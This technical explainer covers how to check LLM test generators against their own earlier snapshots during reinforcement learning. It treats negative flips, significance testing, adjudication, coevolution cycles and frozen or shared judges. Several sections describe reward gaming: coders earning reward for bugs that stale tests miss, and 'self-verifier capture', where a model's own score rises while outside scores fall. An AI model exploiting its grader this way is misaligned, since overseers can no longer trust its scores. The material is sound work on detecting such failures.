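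| Same answer | 880 |

The current generator's errors are the cases that it alone gets wrong plus the cases that both get wrong. The snapshot's errors are the cases that it alone gets wrong plus, again, the cases that both get wrong. When developers subtract one total from the other, the cases that both get wrong cancel out:

e_new − e_old = (share only the current generator gets wrong) − (share only the snapshot gets wrong).

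In the example, this is 3% − 8%, so the error rate fell by 5 percentage points despite 30 new errors. When only one side is wrong, the two answers must differ, so every case that affects this change is among the 120 disagreements, and developers can ignore the other 880. For a function that returns only True or False, the third row is always empty, and knowing the correct answer to a disagreement is enough to tell which side is wrong.

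The 880 agreements may contain shared errors, which the comparison can't detect. If both generators give the same wrong answer on 10 of those cases, the error rate fell from 10% to 5%. If they do so on 400, it fell from 49% to 44%. The drop is five percentage points either way, so developers can measure it from the disagreements alone. But the disagreements show only that the current generator's error rate is at least 4%. To estimate the full rate, developers also have to check a random sample of the agreements, and the number of errors they find will depend on how often related models make the same mistakes.

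The same subtraction works for test suites' verdicts on a pool of labelled programs, where a suite is wrong if it rejects a correct program or accepts a faulty one. The result depends on the mix of programs. If the current generator's suites catch 80 more faulty programs than the snapshot's but also reject 30 more correct ones, they give 50 more right verdicts overall. If the pool had the same correct programs but a third as many faulty ones, they would catch only about 27 more faulty programs and still reject 30 more correct ones, a net loss of about 3 verdicts. Developers should therefore report the two kinds of error separately.

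### Updates that improve the average and break old successes

The 30 new errors in the example are negative flips, cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The 80 corrections are positive flips. Researchers report negative flips as a share of different totals. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on computer vision, divides them by all cases, which gives 3% in the example. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide them by the cases the old model got right. If there are 10 shared errors, that is 30 out of 900, or 3.3%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also gives them as a share of the new model's errors, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. The last two figures depend on the number of shared errors, so developers can't calculate them from the disagreements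 alone.

Sheng and Lu measured negative flips in programs written by successive releases of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model wrote one program per task by always choosing the most likely next word.

| Update | HumanEval: gain in accuracy | HumanEval: solved tasks lost | MBPP: gain in accuracy | MBPP: solved tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +1.2 points | 12.0% | +2.8 points | 13.5% |
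| Llama 3 to 3.1 | +6.1 points | 19.8% | +2.2 points | 10.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +13.0 points | 23.3% | +9.4 points | 14.0% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +6.1 points | 10.4% | +8.5 points | 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +18.3 points | 25.4% | +15.0 points | 12.9% |

All five updates raised accuracy on both benchmarks, but each new model failed at least a tenth of the tasks the old model had solved. Qwen3 solved about two more HumanEval tasks than Qwen2.5 but failed 15 of the 125 that Qwen2.5 had solved, so it must have solved about 17 that Qwen2.5 had failed. Some of these changes are probably noise, and Sheng and Lu cite Cacioli's argument that repeated sampling gives a more reliable measure than a single answer per task.

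Flips also occur between stages of a single model's training. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 fine-tuned models with the models they started from, on mathematics and science questions. Each fine-tuned model failed some questions that its original model had answered correctly. Averaged over three benchmarks, these made up between 6.1% and 16.0% of all questions. One fine-tuned model, OpenR1-7B, scored 56.6% on a set of olympiad problems, up from 42.5% before fine-tuning. It newly failed 9.2% of the problems, so it must have newly solved 23.3%.

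Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning and saved eight checkpoints. On the olympiad problems, the final model scored 39.7% and failed another 19.0% that at least one checkpoint had solved. Answers often switched between right and wrong from one checkpoint to the next. Across all their training runs and the three main benchmarks, the share of problems that the final model failed but a checkpoint had solved ranged from 6.4% to 56.1%, but lucky guesses inflate the top of that range. The 56.1% comes from a model that scored 25.3% on a multiple-choice test where guessing scores about 25%, and it had eight chances to guess each answer, one per checkpoint.

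*MUSCLE* (2024), a paper on making updates compatible with earlier versions, reports negative flip rates that reach more than 60%, with more flips where accuracy improved less. The subtraction above partly explains this. If 20% of cases change between right and wrong, a gain of 10 points leaves 5% negative flips and a gain of 2 points leaves 9%. Sheng and Lu's HumanEval results don't follow that pattern, since Gemma had the largest gain and also lost the largest share of solved tasks. That share was large in large part because the older Gemma model had solved only 67 tasks. As a share of all 164 tasks, negative flips ranged from about 6% to 10%, with no clear relation to the gain.

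*MUSCLE* also found many more flips in summarisation, where the score is a continuous measure of word overlap and changes with almost any rewording. A graded score for tests, such as the number of faulty programs caught, would probably produce more flips too.

None of these studies measured a test generator. If flips are as common in test generators, a generator may stop testing things that an earlier snapshot tested correctly even while its average rises, and a coder that trains on its tests will earn reward for the corresponding mistakes. The 30 negative flips are worth reading one by one, because 25 of them might come from the same type of problem.

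### Is the difference larger than chance?

A split of 80 to 30 looks decisive, but a split of 8 to 3 might be luck. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses only the cases in which exactly one side is wrong. If neither generator is better overall, each of these cases is like a coin toss. With b cases that only the current generator gets wrong and c that only the snapshot gets wrong, the test statistic is

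(b − c)² / (b + c).

For 30 and 80, the statistic is 2,500/110, or 22.7. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 5% of the time, and a value of at least 22.7 about twice in a million. For small counts, calculating the coin-toss probability directly is better. A split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 happens by chance 23% of the time.

The test compares the two error rates, so a split of 55 to 55 gives a statistic of zero even though 55 cases broke. Developers also need the size of the change and its uncertainty. With n cases, the standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, which is about 1.0 percentage point here, so the 95% confidence interval for the fall in error runs from 3.0 to 7.0 points. Both calculations treat the cases as independent. If many inputs come from the same task, developers should resample by task instead.

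Often developers can't check all 120 disagreements. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) notes that comparing two versions of a deployed model often means labelling their disagreements by hand, which is costly. Suppose they check 40, chosen at random, and find 27 that only the snapshot got wrong, 10 that only the current generator got wrong and 3 that both got wrong. The estimated change is

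0.12 × (10 − 27)/40 = −0.051,

or a fall of 5.1 points. The standard error now has two sources. Choosing 40 of the 120 disagreements contributes about 1.4 points, and drawing the 1,000 cases in the first place contributes about 1.0. Together they make 1.7 points, and the interval runs from 1.8 to 8.4. If developers had instead checked 40 cases drawn from all 1,000, only about five would have been disagreements, and the standard error would have been about 5 points.

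Developers have to choose the 40 disagreements at random. If they check the 40 easiest instead, the other 80 could all be regressions or all be improvements, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 9.7 points to a rise of 6.3.

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system built on the same principle, which automatically checks each new version of a model before accepting it. Users can set conditions such as a maximum disagreement rate with the old version and a minimum gain in accuracy. The system measures the disagreement rate on unlabelled data and needs labels only where the two versions differ. If they differ on at most 10% of cases, it needs roughly 22,000 cases but only 2,188 labels to estimate the difference in accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability. A standard bound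 requires more than 46,000 labels just to measure one model's accuracy that precisely.

They also calculated how many cases are needed when the same ones are reused for several checks. If developers see the result of each check and adjust their next model accordingly, they gradually tune it to those cases. For 32 checks under the same conditions, the system needs about 29,000 cases if developers don't see the results and 67,000 if they do.

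### Finding out which side is right

Developers need adjudication, which means settling each disagreement with a trusted source. Predicting negative flips from the models' own behaviour would take less work, but it is unreliable on code. Sheng and Lu tested whether flips occur mainly where the old model had low confidence. They measured how often a randomly chosen flip ranked as riskier than a randomly chosen case that stayed correct, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result was 0.74 to 0.84 on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, but only 0.44 to 0.64 on the code benchmark HumanEval and 0.48 to 0.70 on MBPP, another code benchmark. Other signals, such as how much the new model lowered the probability of the old answer, sometimes did better on code, but none was best across tasks or updates.

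The reference solution is the quickest source of correct answers. It runs on 120 inputs in seconds, and its answer is right whenever the solution is correct and the input is legal. The main danger is that the same solution may have supplied the reward during training. Suppose it has a fault that the current generator has learned to repeat, and that this fault accounts for 20 of the 30 cases that only the current generator gets wrong. Judging by the reference solution would credit those 20 cases to the current generator, giving a count of 100 to 10 instead of 80 to 30. The error rate would appear to fall by 9 points instead of 5. The snapshot comes from before much of that training, so its disagreements may be evidence of the fault, but relying on the reference solution would discard them. Running a second, independently written solution on the same inputs exposes many such faults, because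 one of the two must be wrong wherever they differ.

A brute-force solver tries every possibility and is usually so simple that a subtle fault is unlikely, but it can handle only small inputs. In the football task from Xu and colleagues, it could list every order in which the goals might have been scored and count the draws in each. If no intermediate scores are given, a match that ends 10:10 can unfold in 184,756 ways, which a computer checks easily, but one that ends 20:20 can unfold in about 138 billion. Disagreements on large inputs therefore remain open, and an estimate from small inputs doesn't carry over to them because the generators may well make different kinds of mistake there. The solver's author may also have misread the task in the same way as one of the generators.

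For some tasks, developers can check an answer against the specification without computing the correct answer themselves. If the task is to sort a list, the right answer contains the same items in ascending order, and a few lines of code can verify this. However, a check can miss errors in any property it doesn't test. If it tests the order but doesn't compare the items, it would accept an empty list.

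A human reader can work from the task description alone and can notice that a description is unclear, which none of the automatic methods does. Human labelling is slow, however. Renggli and colleagues assume five seconds per label, or about three hours for 2,188 labels. That is plausible for simple labels, but working out the expected output of a contest problem takes much longer. At five minutes each, 120 disagreements take ten hours and 2,188 take more than 180. People also make mistakes in long calculations, and a reader who knows which answer comes from the newer model may favour it. Showing the two answers in random order without names prevents this bias.

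Random mistakes in adjudication make the change look smaller than it is. If the adjudicator picks the wrong side in 10% of the cases where exactly one side is right, the split of 80 to 30 becomes 75 to 35 on average, and the measured fall in error is 4 points instead of 5. Mistakes that favour one side are more serious, because they can exaggerate the change or reverse its direction. Adjudicating more cases doesn't correct either kind of mistake. Developers can estimate how common the mistakes are by having a second source adjudicate a random sample of the disagreements.

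### Tasks with two defensible answers

Two generators can disagree when both answers are reasonable. Suppose a task asks whether a historical year was a leap year but doesn't name a calendar. The year 1700 was a leap year in England, which still used the Julian calendar, but not in countries that had adopted the Gregorian one. One generator may answer True for 1700 and the other False.

Such tasks violate the assumption behind the bounds. If two different answers can both be right, generators can disagree without either being wrong, so d can exceed e_old + e_new. Valentin and colleagues' method would then flag a task even though every program is acceptable. They list ambiguous descriptions and incorrect reference solutions as threats to their results, and used a hand-verified version of MBPP to reduce the risk.

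Developers can put ambiguous disagreements in a separate category. Suppose 20 of the 110 one-sided cases are ambiguous, 15 of them previously counted in favour of the current generator and 5 in favour of the snapshot. Without them the split is 65 to 25, and the fall in error is 4 points instead of 5. A reference solution would have hidden the ambiguity, because it always returns one answer and the other is marked wrong.

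Ambiguous cases can still lower the coder's reward. If training moves the generator from the Julian reading to the Gregorian one, a program that passed all the tests last week may fail this week, even though neither the program nor the tests contain an error.

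## What can earlier snapshots show, and when do they go out of date?

Most training runs save copies of the model at intervals, so developers rarely have to make snapshots specially. Choosing what to test them on is harder, because the coder's mistakes change during training and a generator may lose the ability to catch the early ones. Researchers in competitive coevolution, who evolve two populations against each other, ran into this problem in the 1990s and developed several ways to measure it.

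### Progress that goes in circles

Suppose that in the leap-year task the coder has found two wrong programs but not the correct one, and that the generator writes one test at a time:

| Stage | Generator's test | Coder's program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1900, expects False | Checks only for 4 | fail |
| 2 | 1900, expects False | Checks for 4 and 100, forgets 400 | pass |
| 3 | 2000, expects True | Checks for 4 and 100, forgets 400 | fail |
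| 4 | 2000, expects True | Checks only for 4 | pass |

After stage 4 the generator returns to 1900 and the sequence starts again. Each side earns more reward whenever it changes, and both tests are sound, yet neither model improves. In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) describe the same loop, in which each side in turn adopts a strategy that beats the other's current one, until both are back where they started. They call this a limit cycle and say it is the most common outcome of competitive coevolution experiments. A coder can escape the cycle by writing a correct program, which passes every sound test, but evolving robots may have no equivalent. Until it finds such a program, the rewards do nothing to end the cycle.

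Simione and Nolfi distinguish three kinds of progress. Local progress means doing better against current opponents, historical progress means doing better against earlier opponents as well, and global progress means doing better against opponents in general, including ones never met before. In the leap-year loop, the generator makes local progress at stages 1 and 3 but no historical progress.

### A table of snapshots

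To tell these kinds of progress apart, developers can save both models at intervals and run every saved generator's tests on every saved coder's programs. The invented example below uses models saved at four points in training. Each cell gives the percentage of a coder's buggy programs that a generator's tests catch.

| | Coder 1 | Coder 2 | Coder 3 | Coder 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 1 | 60 | 48 | 35 | 25 |
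| Generator 2 | 54 | 64 | 50 | 38 |
| Generator 3 | 43 | 58 | 68 | 54 |
| Generator 4 | 30 | 47 | 63 | 72 |

A developer who always tests the current generator on the current coder sees only the diagonal, which rises steadily from 60 to 72. The first column falls from 60 to 30, so the generator has lost half its ability to catch the first coder's mistakes. The last column rises from 25 to 72, so it has become much better at catching the latest coder's mistakes. Averaged over all four coders, generators 1 to 4 score 42, 51.5, 55.75 and 53, so generator 3 is the best overall, although generator 4 is the best against the latest coder.

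Only the numbers within a column are directly comparable, because along a row the programs change too.

The loss in the first column does no harm as long as the coder never repeats its early mistakes. However, a coder that trains on generator 4's tests gets full reward for 70% of buggy programs like coder 1's, so training no longer discourages most of those mistakes. If developers later used generator 4 to train a new, weaker coder, the missed bugs would probably become a problem immediately.

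Simione and Nolfi describe three classic methods, each of which fills in part of this table. Cliff and Miller's plots show how each individual does against opponents from earlier generations. They correspond to the diagonal and the cells below it, and measure historical progress. Nolfi and Floreano's master tournament adds opponents from later generations, which fills the whole square. The cells above the diagonal show how a generator copes with programs it could not have met, but developers can fill them only after the coder has trained further. Miconi took opponents from a separate run of the same experiment. For a test generator, this would mean adding columns for coders from a second training run with a different random seed. Those columns are the best evidence of global progress, because the generator never adapted to those coders.

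Pairing twenty snapshots of each model gives 400 cells. If the generator sees only the task description, filling them takes little compute, because each generator snapshot writes its tests once and the same tests run on all the programs. If the generator sees the program it has to break, as in the second stage of Xu and colleagues' training, it has to write new tests for every cell.

*Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) points out a weakness of the master tournament, which counts how many opponents each champion beats but not which ones. If strategy A beats 499 of 500 opponents and strategy B beats 498, A ranks higher even if B beats A. The paper instead uses Stanley and Miikkulainen's dominance tournament, in which a new champion joins a list of dominant strategies only if it beats every strategy already on it. The dominance tournament also takes far fewer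 comparisons.

Test generators don't play against each other, so developers would need another rule for adding a snapshot to the list, such as requiring it to catch at least as many buggy programs in every column as earlier snapshots. Generator 2 would fail this rule, because it catches 54% of coder 1's buggy programs while generator 1 catches 60%. The rule detects forgetting early, but without an allowance for noise it would reject almost every new snapshot.

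### What long runs of coevolution found

Simione and Nolfi evolved simulated predator and prey robots for 150,000 generations, with 80 robots on each side. A predator scores from 0 to 1, with higher scores for catching the prey sooner, and the prey scores 1 minus the predator's score. Simione and Nolfi compared an ordinary algorithm, which evaluates every robot against every current opponent, with two versions of a new one.

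In each phase of 100 generations, the new algorithm evolves ten robots against ten opponents selected from a pool of 80. It then ranks the 80 original robots and the ten evolved ones against all 80 opponents and keeps the best 80. A change that helps against the ten training opponents but hurts against the rest therefore tends to disappear. The standard version picks ten opponents that differ from one another and gives extra credit for success against strong opponents. The simplified version picks the ten fittest and ranks by average score.

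| Algorithm | Historical progress until generation (predators, prey) | Global progress until generation (predators, prey) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 130,000 and 140,000 | 80,000 and 120,000 |
| Simplified | 140,000 and 140,000 | 90,000 and 110,000 |
| Ordinary | none | none |

The test for global progress was whether later robots did significantly better than earlier ones against the opponents of generation 150,000. The test for historical progress was whether robots did better against old opponents than against current ones. This test was weaker because robots could also pass it if the old opponents were poor. Each result comes from five runs, so the exact generations are uncertain, but the contrast with the ordinary algorithm is clear.

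The scores against current opponents were misleading in the opposite direction from those in the invented table. Predators' scores against current prey fell to about 0.25 by the end of the run, which looks like decline. However, the final predators scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. They had improved, but less than the prey.

An archive of old opponents can give misleading results if training uses it. In the "hall of fame" method of Rosin and Belew, every individual trains against the best opponents of all past generations. According to Simione and Nolfi, robots that Nolfi and Floreano evolved in this way did better and better against the archive, but they were less effective than robots evolved without one. The robots evolved with the archive had adapted to the particular opponents in it. Developers of a test generator should therefore keep two collections of old programs,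 one that training may use and one that it never uses.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, apply this rule to an evaluation metric that itself evolves. The metric combines small checks, each of which looks for one kind of defect. Only ten tasks with reference answers guide its evolution, and a separate locked set, never used for training, measures how well it works on other tasks. They used the metric to train a system that learns skills for writing code, database queries and reports. The system gained 88% to 110% as much as it did when trained on true answers or, for reports, on the best available scoring guide. Without the safeguards that tie the metric to the ten tasks, it collapsed into a check that no longer separated good work from bad.

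### Fixed and rolling snapshots

Developers also have to choose how old the snapshot should be. Suppose the share of buggy programs that the generator catches in a fixed pool falls by 1 percentage point at every check, and an alarm goes off at a drop of 2 points. If developers always compare with the previous checkpoint, they see a 1-point drop each time and the alarm never goes off, even though the generator has lost 10 points after ten checks. Comparing with the first snapshot instead sets off the alarm at the second check.

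When the loss is steady, comparing against a rolling snapshot that is always k checks old shows k times the loss per check. With k = 5, a loss of 0.4 points per check is enough to reach the 2-point limit. A loss of 0.3 points per check shows up as only 1.5 points, even after 40 checks, when the total loss is 12 points.

A fixed snapshot can miss a decline that follows a larger gain. Suppose the generator gains 20 points over the first 20 checks and then loses 10 over the next 10. It is still 10 points better than the first snapshot, so a comparison with that snapshot raises no alarm. A comparison with a rolling snapshot from five checks earlier raises an alarm at the fourth check of the decline.

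Very old snapshots also make regressions harder to find, because they disagree with the current generator on so many other inputs. Suppose a generator improved as much as CURE's did, from 27.8% right to 73.3%, on a pool of 1,000 inputs, but training broke a tenth of the answers that were right at the start. There would be 28 regressions among at least 511 disagreements, or about one in 18. If the snapshot had instead been right on 70% of inputs, with the same final accuracy and again a tenth of its right answers broken, there would be 70 regressions among at least 173 disagreements, or about two in five, and a reviewer would find them much faster.

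Comparing with the best snapshot so far avoids most of these problems but adds a statistical one. If 20 snapshots are equally good and each measured score has an independent sampling error of 1.3 points, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be 2.4 points too high. The next checkpoint will then seem to have lost more than 2 points even if it is just as good. Developers can avoid this by retesting the chosen snapshot on fresh tasks before using it as the standard.

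*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) uses a similar compromise to stabilise training in games. Each population keeps one reference individual, the marker, and replaces it only when a candidate meets set criteria. An individual's fitness combines its score against the marker with its average score against a sample of current opponents. In rock-paper-scissors with three strategies, where training easily cycles, the method ended 0.0005 from the balanced strategy (measured as a divergence between probability distributions), while the same kind of optimiser without the marker ended at 0.088. With 1,000 strategies the difference was small, at 0.0108 against 0.0114. In two coordination games both methods reached the target. These experiments used the marker to guide training, so they don't show how well it would work as an alarm.

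### Code-A1's bank of failed tests

Developers can also keep a record of earlier training by saving old tests. Code-A1 (by Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind CURE) trains a coder and a test generator as separate models with opposed rewards. The generator sees the program it has to break and writes five tests for it. The system runs the tests on a reference solution and corrects any wrong expected outputs. It saves the tests that the coder's programs fail in the Mistake Book, which has a separate list for each task. After every training step, the system adds new failures and removes old tests that the programs now pass.

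Let H be the share of Mistake Book tests that a program passes, N the share of new tests it passes, and V the share of the generator's tests that are valid. When the Mistake Book has tests for a task, the rewards are

coder's reward = ½(H + N)

generator's reward = ½V + ½ × ½(H − N + 1).

The generator therefore gets a higher reward when its new tests are harder than the old ones the coder once failed. The Mistake Book steadies the coder's reward because the new tests count for only half of it. If the generator happens to write an easy set and N jumps from 0.4 to 0.9, the coder's reward rises by 0.5 without the Mistake Book, but by 0.25 (from 0.5 to 0.75) with the Mistake Book and H = 0.6.

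Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with and without the Mistake Book. Without it, the coder scored 69.66% instead of 72.69% on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, and averaged 55.78% instead of 56.95% over three benchmarks. Removing the Mistake Book made little difference to the generator.

The tests in the Mistake Book change as the coder improves, so the book is not a fixed benchmark. Suppose it holds ten tests for a task and the coder now passes six, so H is 0.6. Those six tests then leave the book. If the coder makes the same mistakes the next time the task comes up, it passes none of the remaining tests, and H is 0. With N at 0.4 both times, the coder's reward falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the difficulty part of the generator's reward falls from 0.6 to 0.3, even though neither model has changed.

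The Mistake Book also keeps each test only until the coder passes it. Wang and colleagues credit the book with stopping the coder from reintroducing bugs it has already fixed, but if a mistake comes back after its test is removed, only a new test can catch it. Developers who want to measure the coder could copy every test that enters the Mistake Book to a separate archive and never delete any. To measure the generator, they would need an archive of the programs that failed, like the columns of the snapshot table.

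### A frozen judge that goes stale

A snapshot can also supply the reward. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) shows in detail what then goes wrong in models that can both draw images and assess them. Such a model can train by reinforcement learning on its own scores. It draws 12 images for a prompt, and its judging part scores how well each one matches it.

The drawing and judging parts share weights, so an update to one also changes the other. To isolate this effect, Chen and Pan trained a model called Scale-RAE in two ways, with five runs of each. In the first, the judge shared its weights with the generator and changed along with it. In the second, a copy of the judge from before training supplied every score. Three outside scorers also rated the images but had no influence on training. Self-verifier capture is their name for the case in which the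 model's own score rises while the outside scores fall. It occurred in both set-ups:

| | Frozen judge | Shared judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change on GenEval, a benchmark of how well images match prompts | −7.6 points | −9.4 points |
| Change on DPG-Bench, a second benchmark | −3.0 points | −3.9 points |
| Gap between the rise in own score and the change in outside score, range over five runs | 1.93 to 2.99 | 4.85 to 6.51 |
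| Judge's AUC on a fixed probe after training | 0.812 | 0.630 |

The unit of the gap is the standard deviation of the scores before training. The probe is a fixed set of 300 prompts, each with one good and one bad image, which the researchers prepared before training. The AUC is the probability that the judge scores the good image above the bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Even with a frozen judge, the generator found images that the judge overrated. The images were coherent and not repetitive, but they departed from the prompt, for example by showing a van instead of a white truck. With a shared judge, training also damaged the judge, whose AUC fell in all five runs. As a control, Chen and Pan used a different reward, based on how well the model could remove noise added to its own images. The images became less varied, but the GenEval score changed by only 0.2 to 0.3 points,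 so training a model on its own scores doesn't always lead to capture.

Both problems could affect test generators. A coder that trains on tests from a frozen generator can learn to write incorrect programs that the generator's tests don't catch. If one model writes both the code and the tests, as in CURE, training the coder also changes the generator. CURE's ground-truth tests protect its coder from the first problem, but replacing them with generated tests would remove this protection.

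The frozen judge scored 0.812 on the probe throughout because neither the judge nor the probe changed. But it became much less useful for training. On the images the generator was drawing at the time, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the outside scores fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Checking the judge only on the old probe would have missed this decline. Similarly, generator 1 in the snapshot table always catches 60% of coder 1's buggy programs, but only 25% of coder 4's.

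Updating the frozen judge helped only briefly. Chen and Pan trained for five rounds of 2,000 steps. Between rounds they updated the judge on the generator's current images, using the judge's own labels, and froze it again. Its agreement with the outside scorers recovered after each update and then decayed, and the peak fell each time, from 0.50 after the first update to 0.19 after the fourth (medians of three runs). Developers who replace an old snapshot of a test generator with the current model run a similar risk, because any errors the current model has picked up become part of the new standard. They can guard against this by checking which model is right on a sample of their disagreements before making the switch.

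### Freezing the verifier or training it

Another study seems at first to show the opposite. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems without reference answers. (This is not the Li group that compared checkpoints on olympiad problems.) The model samples many solutions to each problem and also acts as a verifier that judges candidate answers. If at least 60% of the solutions agree, the most common answer becomes the label for training both roles. If fewer than 40% agree, the verifier checks up to five candidate answers, and the most common of those it accepts becomes the label. When agreement is in between, the system uses the most common answer and skips verification.

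When the verifier was frozen, its error rate rose above 35% as the solver improved, while a verifier that kept training became more accurate. On AIME25, a set of competition problems, the solver got 18.2% of problems right per attempt when the verifier kept training and 9.8% when it was frozen, compared with 7.8% for the untrained model. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts was 47.0% when the verifier kept training. With a frozen verifier, training lowered that chance from the untrained model's 31.6% to 28.8%.

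In both studies a frozen judge went out of date, but the results differ on whether updating it helps, probably because the labels came from different sources. In Chen and Pan's shared set-up, the judge changed only as a side effect of training the generator, and in their repeated updates it learned from its own labels. Li and colleagues' verifier learned partly from the solver's majority answers, which are more often right when many solutions agree. This explanation is uncertain because the verifier also learned from labels it had helped to choose, and because one study used images and the other maths. For test generators, execution gives better labels than either method, because a reference solution can correct the expected outputs.

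### Using drift to decide what to check

A locked copy can still help decide where to use scarce outside checks. In Chen and Pan's proposed repair, the judge changes along with the generator for the first 250 steps. The system then saves a locked copy of the judge, which supplies the reward from then on. The live judge keeps changing, and both judges score every new image. The difference between their scores, h, measures how much the live judge overrates or underrates an image compared with the locked one.

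For each group of 12 images, the system averages h² and smooths the result over time. When this value is high compared with recent steps, it sends the three images with the largest h to the outside scorers. The outside scores replace the model's own for those three images and help correct the rest. The system does this on a quarter of the steps to check one image in 16, since ¼ × 3/12 = 1/16.

| Reward on Scale-RAE | Share of images checked | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
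|---|---|---|---|
| No training | none | 0.495 | 76.9 |
| Locked judge only | none | 0.449 | 74.5 |
| Locked judge, checks on a fixed schedule | 1/16 | 0.585 | 80.5 |
| Locked judge, checks where drift is high | 1/16 | 0.602 | 81.3 |
| Outside judge only | all | 0.560 | 79.0 |

Most of the recovery came from having outside checks at all. Choosing them by drift added 1.7 points on GenEval at this budget and 1.9 points at half the budget. The two middle rows also benefit from having the judge score each image at several levels of added noise. Without this scoring, a fixed schedule of checks reached 0.544. Locking the judge removed 89% of the extra harm from shared weights, but the generator still produced images that the locked judge overrated.

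Developers could apply the same idea to a test generator by having the current generator and a locked snapshot predict expected outputs for the same inputs, then adjudicating the tasks where the two differ most. This would be a good way to find problems but a poor way to estimate how common they are, because those tasks are not a random sample.

### Comparisons of real test generators

A search of preprints posted since October 2025 found no case of a test generator being checked against its own snapshots during training. The closest are before-and-after comparisons. Lee and colleagues compared the UTRL generator after its first and second turns of training. Wang and colleagues compared the Code-A1 generator with the original model and with a version that had only had supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers. That version is close to a snapshot from the start of reinforcement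 learning, which comes next in Code-A1.

They measured the share of correct tests and the mutation score (the share of planted faults caught). In the benchmark's k = 5 setting, the results were:

| Generator | Measure | Original model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Correct tests | 16.3% | 14.8% | 27.1% |
| | Mutation score | 22.3% | 29.5% | 26.4% |
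| 3 billion parameters | Correct tests | 20.9% | 23.5% | 30.9% |
| | Mutation score | 42.6% | 36.3% | 49.6% |
| 7 billion parameters | Correct tests | 28.7% | 28.7% | 37.2% |
| | Mutation score | 51.3% | 50.9% | 53.1% |

Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct tests at every model size, but the smallest model's mutation score fell by 3 points compared with the fine-tuned version. The paper's summary score, which multiplies the two measures, rose from 4.35 to 7.14 despite this drop. The drop may not be real, because the test set was a tenth of the full benchmark and the mutation score rose by about 3 points in the k = 1 setting.

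Each version's tests also served as a fixed reward for training a new 1.5-billion-parameter coder. The coder's average score on three benchmarks was 55.40% with tests from the original model, 56.22% with tests from the fine-tuned one and 56.75% with tests from the fully trained one. Human-written tests gave 56.23%. The scores rose with each stage of the generator's training, as one would hope, but the gaps are small.

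One of their examples shows an early generator going out of date. The task was to find all distinct triples in a list that add up to zero. An early solution by the coder returned some triples more than once, but it passed both the human-written tests and those from the generator before training. Later in training, the generator wrote lists with many repeated numbers, such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which exposed the bug. A comparison of the later generator with the early snapshot would have shown a disagreement about this program, and the snapshot would have been wrong.

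*ATGen* (2025) compares its trained generator with other generators, including a 7-billion-parameter one called UTGen, both for choosing among programs and as a source of reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) uses an earlier checkpoint, from the supervised fine-tuning stage, to write the code that produces test inputs, because a later checkpoint might already have collapsed into a narrow pattern that earns reward. The earlier checkpoint writes ten input generators for each problem, and the system keeps a set of inputs only if at least two verified human solutions agree on all the outputs.

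*LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, argues that developers can show a generator's skill transfers only by freezing it and trying it on new opponents, code repositories and styles of specification. For new opponents, they could use Miconi's design with programs from a coder in a separate training run.

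## What can classical test tools add?

Classical test tools can help find mistakes that the current generator shares with its snapshots. Tools such as Randoop (2007) and EvoSuite (2011) choose inputs by rules that don't change as the generator trains. Unlike a generator that reads only the task description, most of these tools need a program to run, which in an audit would normally be the reference solution.

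### How the tools find inputs

Randoop generates random tests for Java classes. According to *TestMap* (2026), it builds sequences of method calls, runs them, and uses the results to discard illegal or redundant ones. Random choice works well when many inputs expose a fault and badly when few do. If a tool draws 100 years at random between 1 and 4000, it has a 53% chance of drawing at least one century year that isn't a multiple of 400, such as 1900, but only a 22% chance of drawing at least one multiple of 400.

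EvoSuite, for Java, and Pynguin, for Python, search for inputs instead. They start with random tests and record which branches the tests reach (a branch is one of the two outcomes of a condition in the program). They keep the tests that come closest to an unreached branch, then combine and alter them to make the next generation. If a branch is taken only when a total equals 500, a test with a total of 480 counts as closer than one with 350. EvoSuite's default algorithm, DynaMOSA, treats every branch as a separate goal. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) cites an evaluation of Pynguin in which DynaMOSA covered 68.0% of branches on average, against 63.6% for random generation.

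Fuzzers such as AFL++ work on raw data. AFL++ alters a few sample inputs by flipping bits, deleting or copying pieces, and splicing two inputs together. It runs the program on each altered input and further alters those that reach parts of the program no earlier input had reached. It reports any input that crashes or hangs the program. Contest problems have strict formats, such as a number n followed by exactly n values, so most of these alterations produce illegal inputs unless developers describe the format to the fuzzer.

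Property-based testing requires a person to describe the valid inputs and a property that every correct result must have. A library such as Hypothesis, for Python, then generates many inputs, checks the property on each, and reduces any failing input to a simpler one that still fails. In the leap-year task, the property could be that any 400 consecutive years include 97 leap years. A program that checks only for divisibility by 4 counts 100, and one that omits the rule about 400 counts 96, so the property exposes both faults without an expected output for any year. But a program that treats 1900 as a leap year instead of 2000, and repeats this mistake every 400 years, would still pass.

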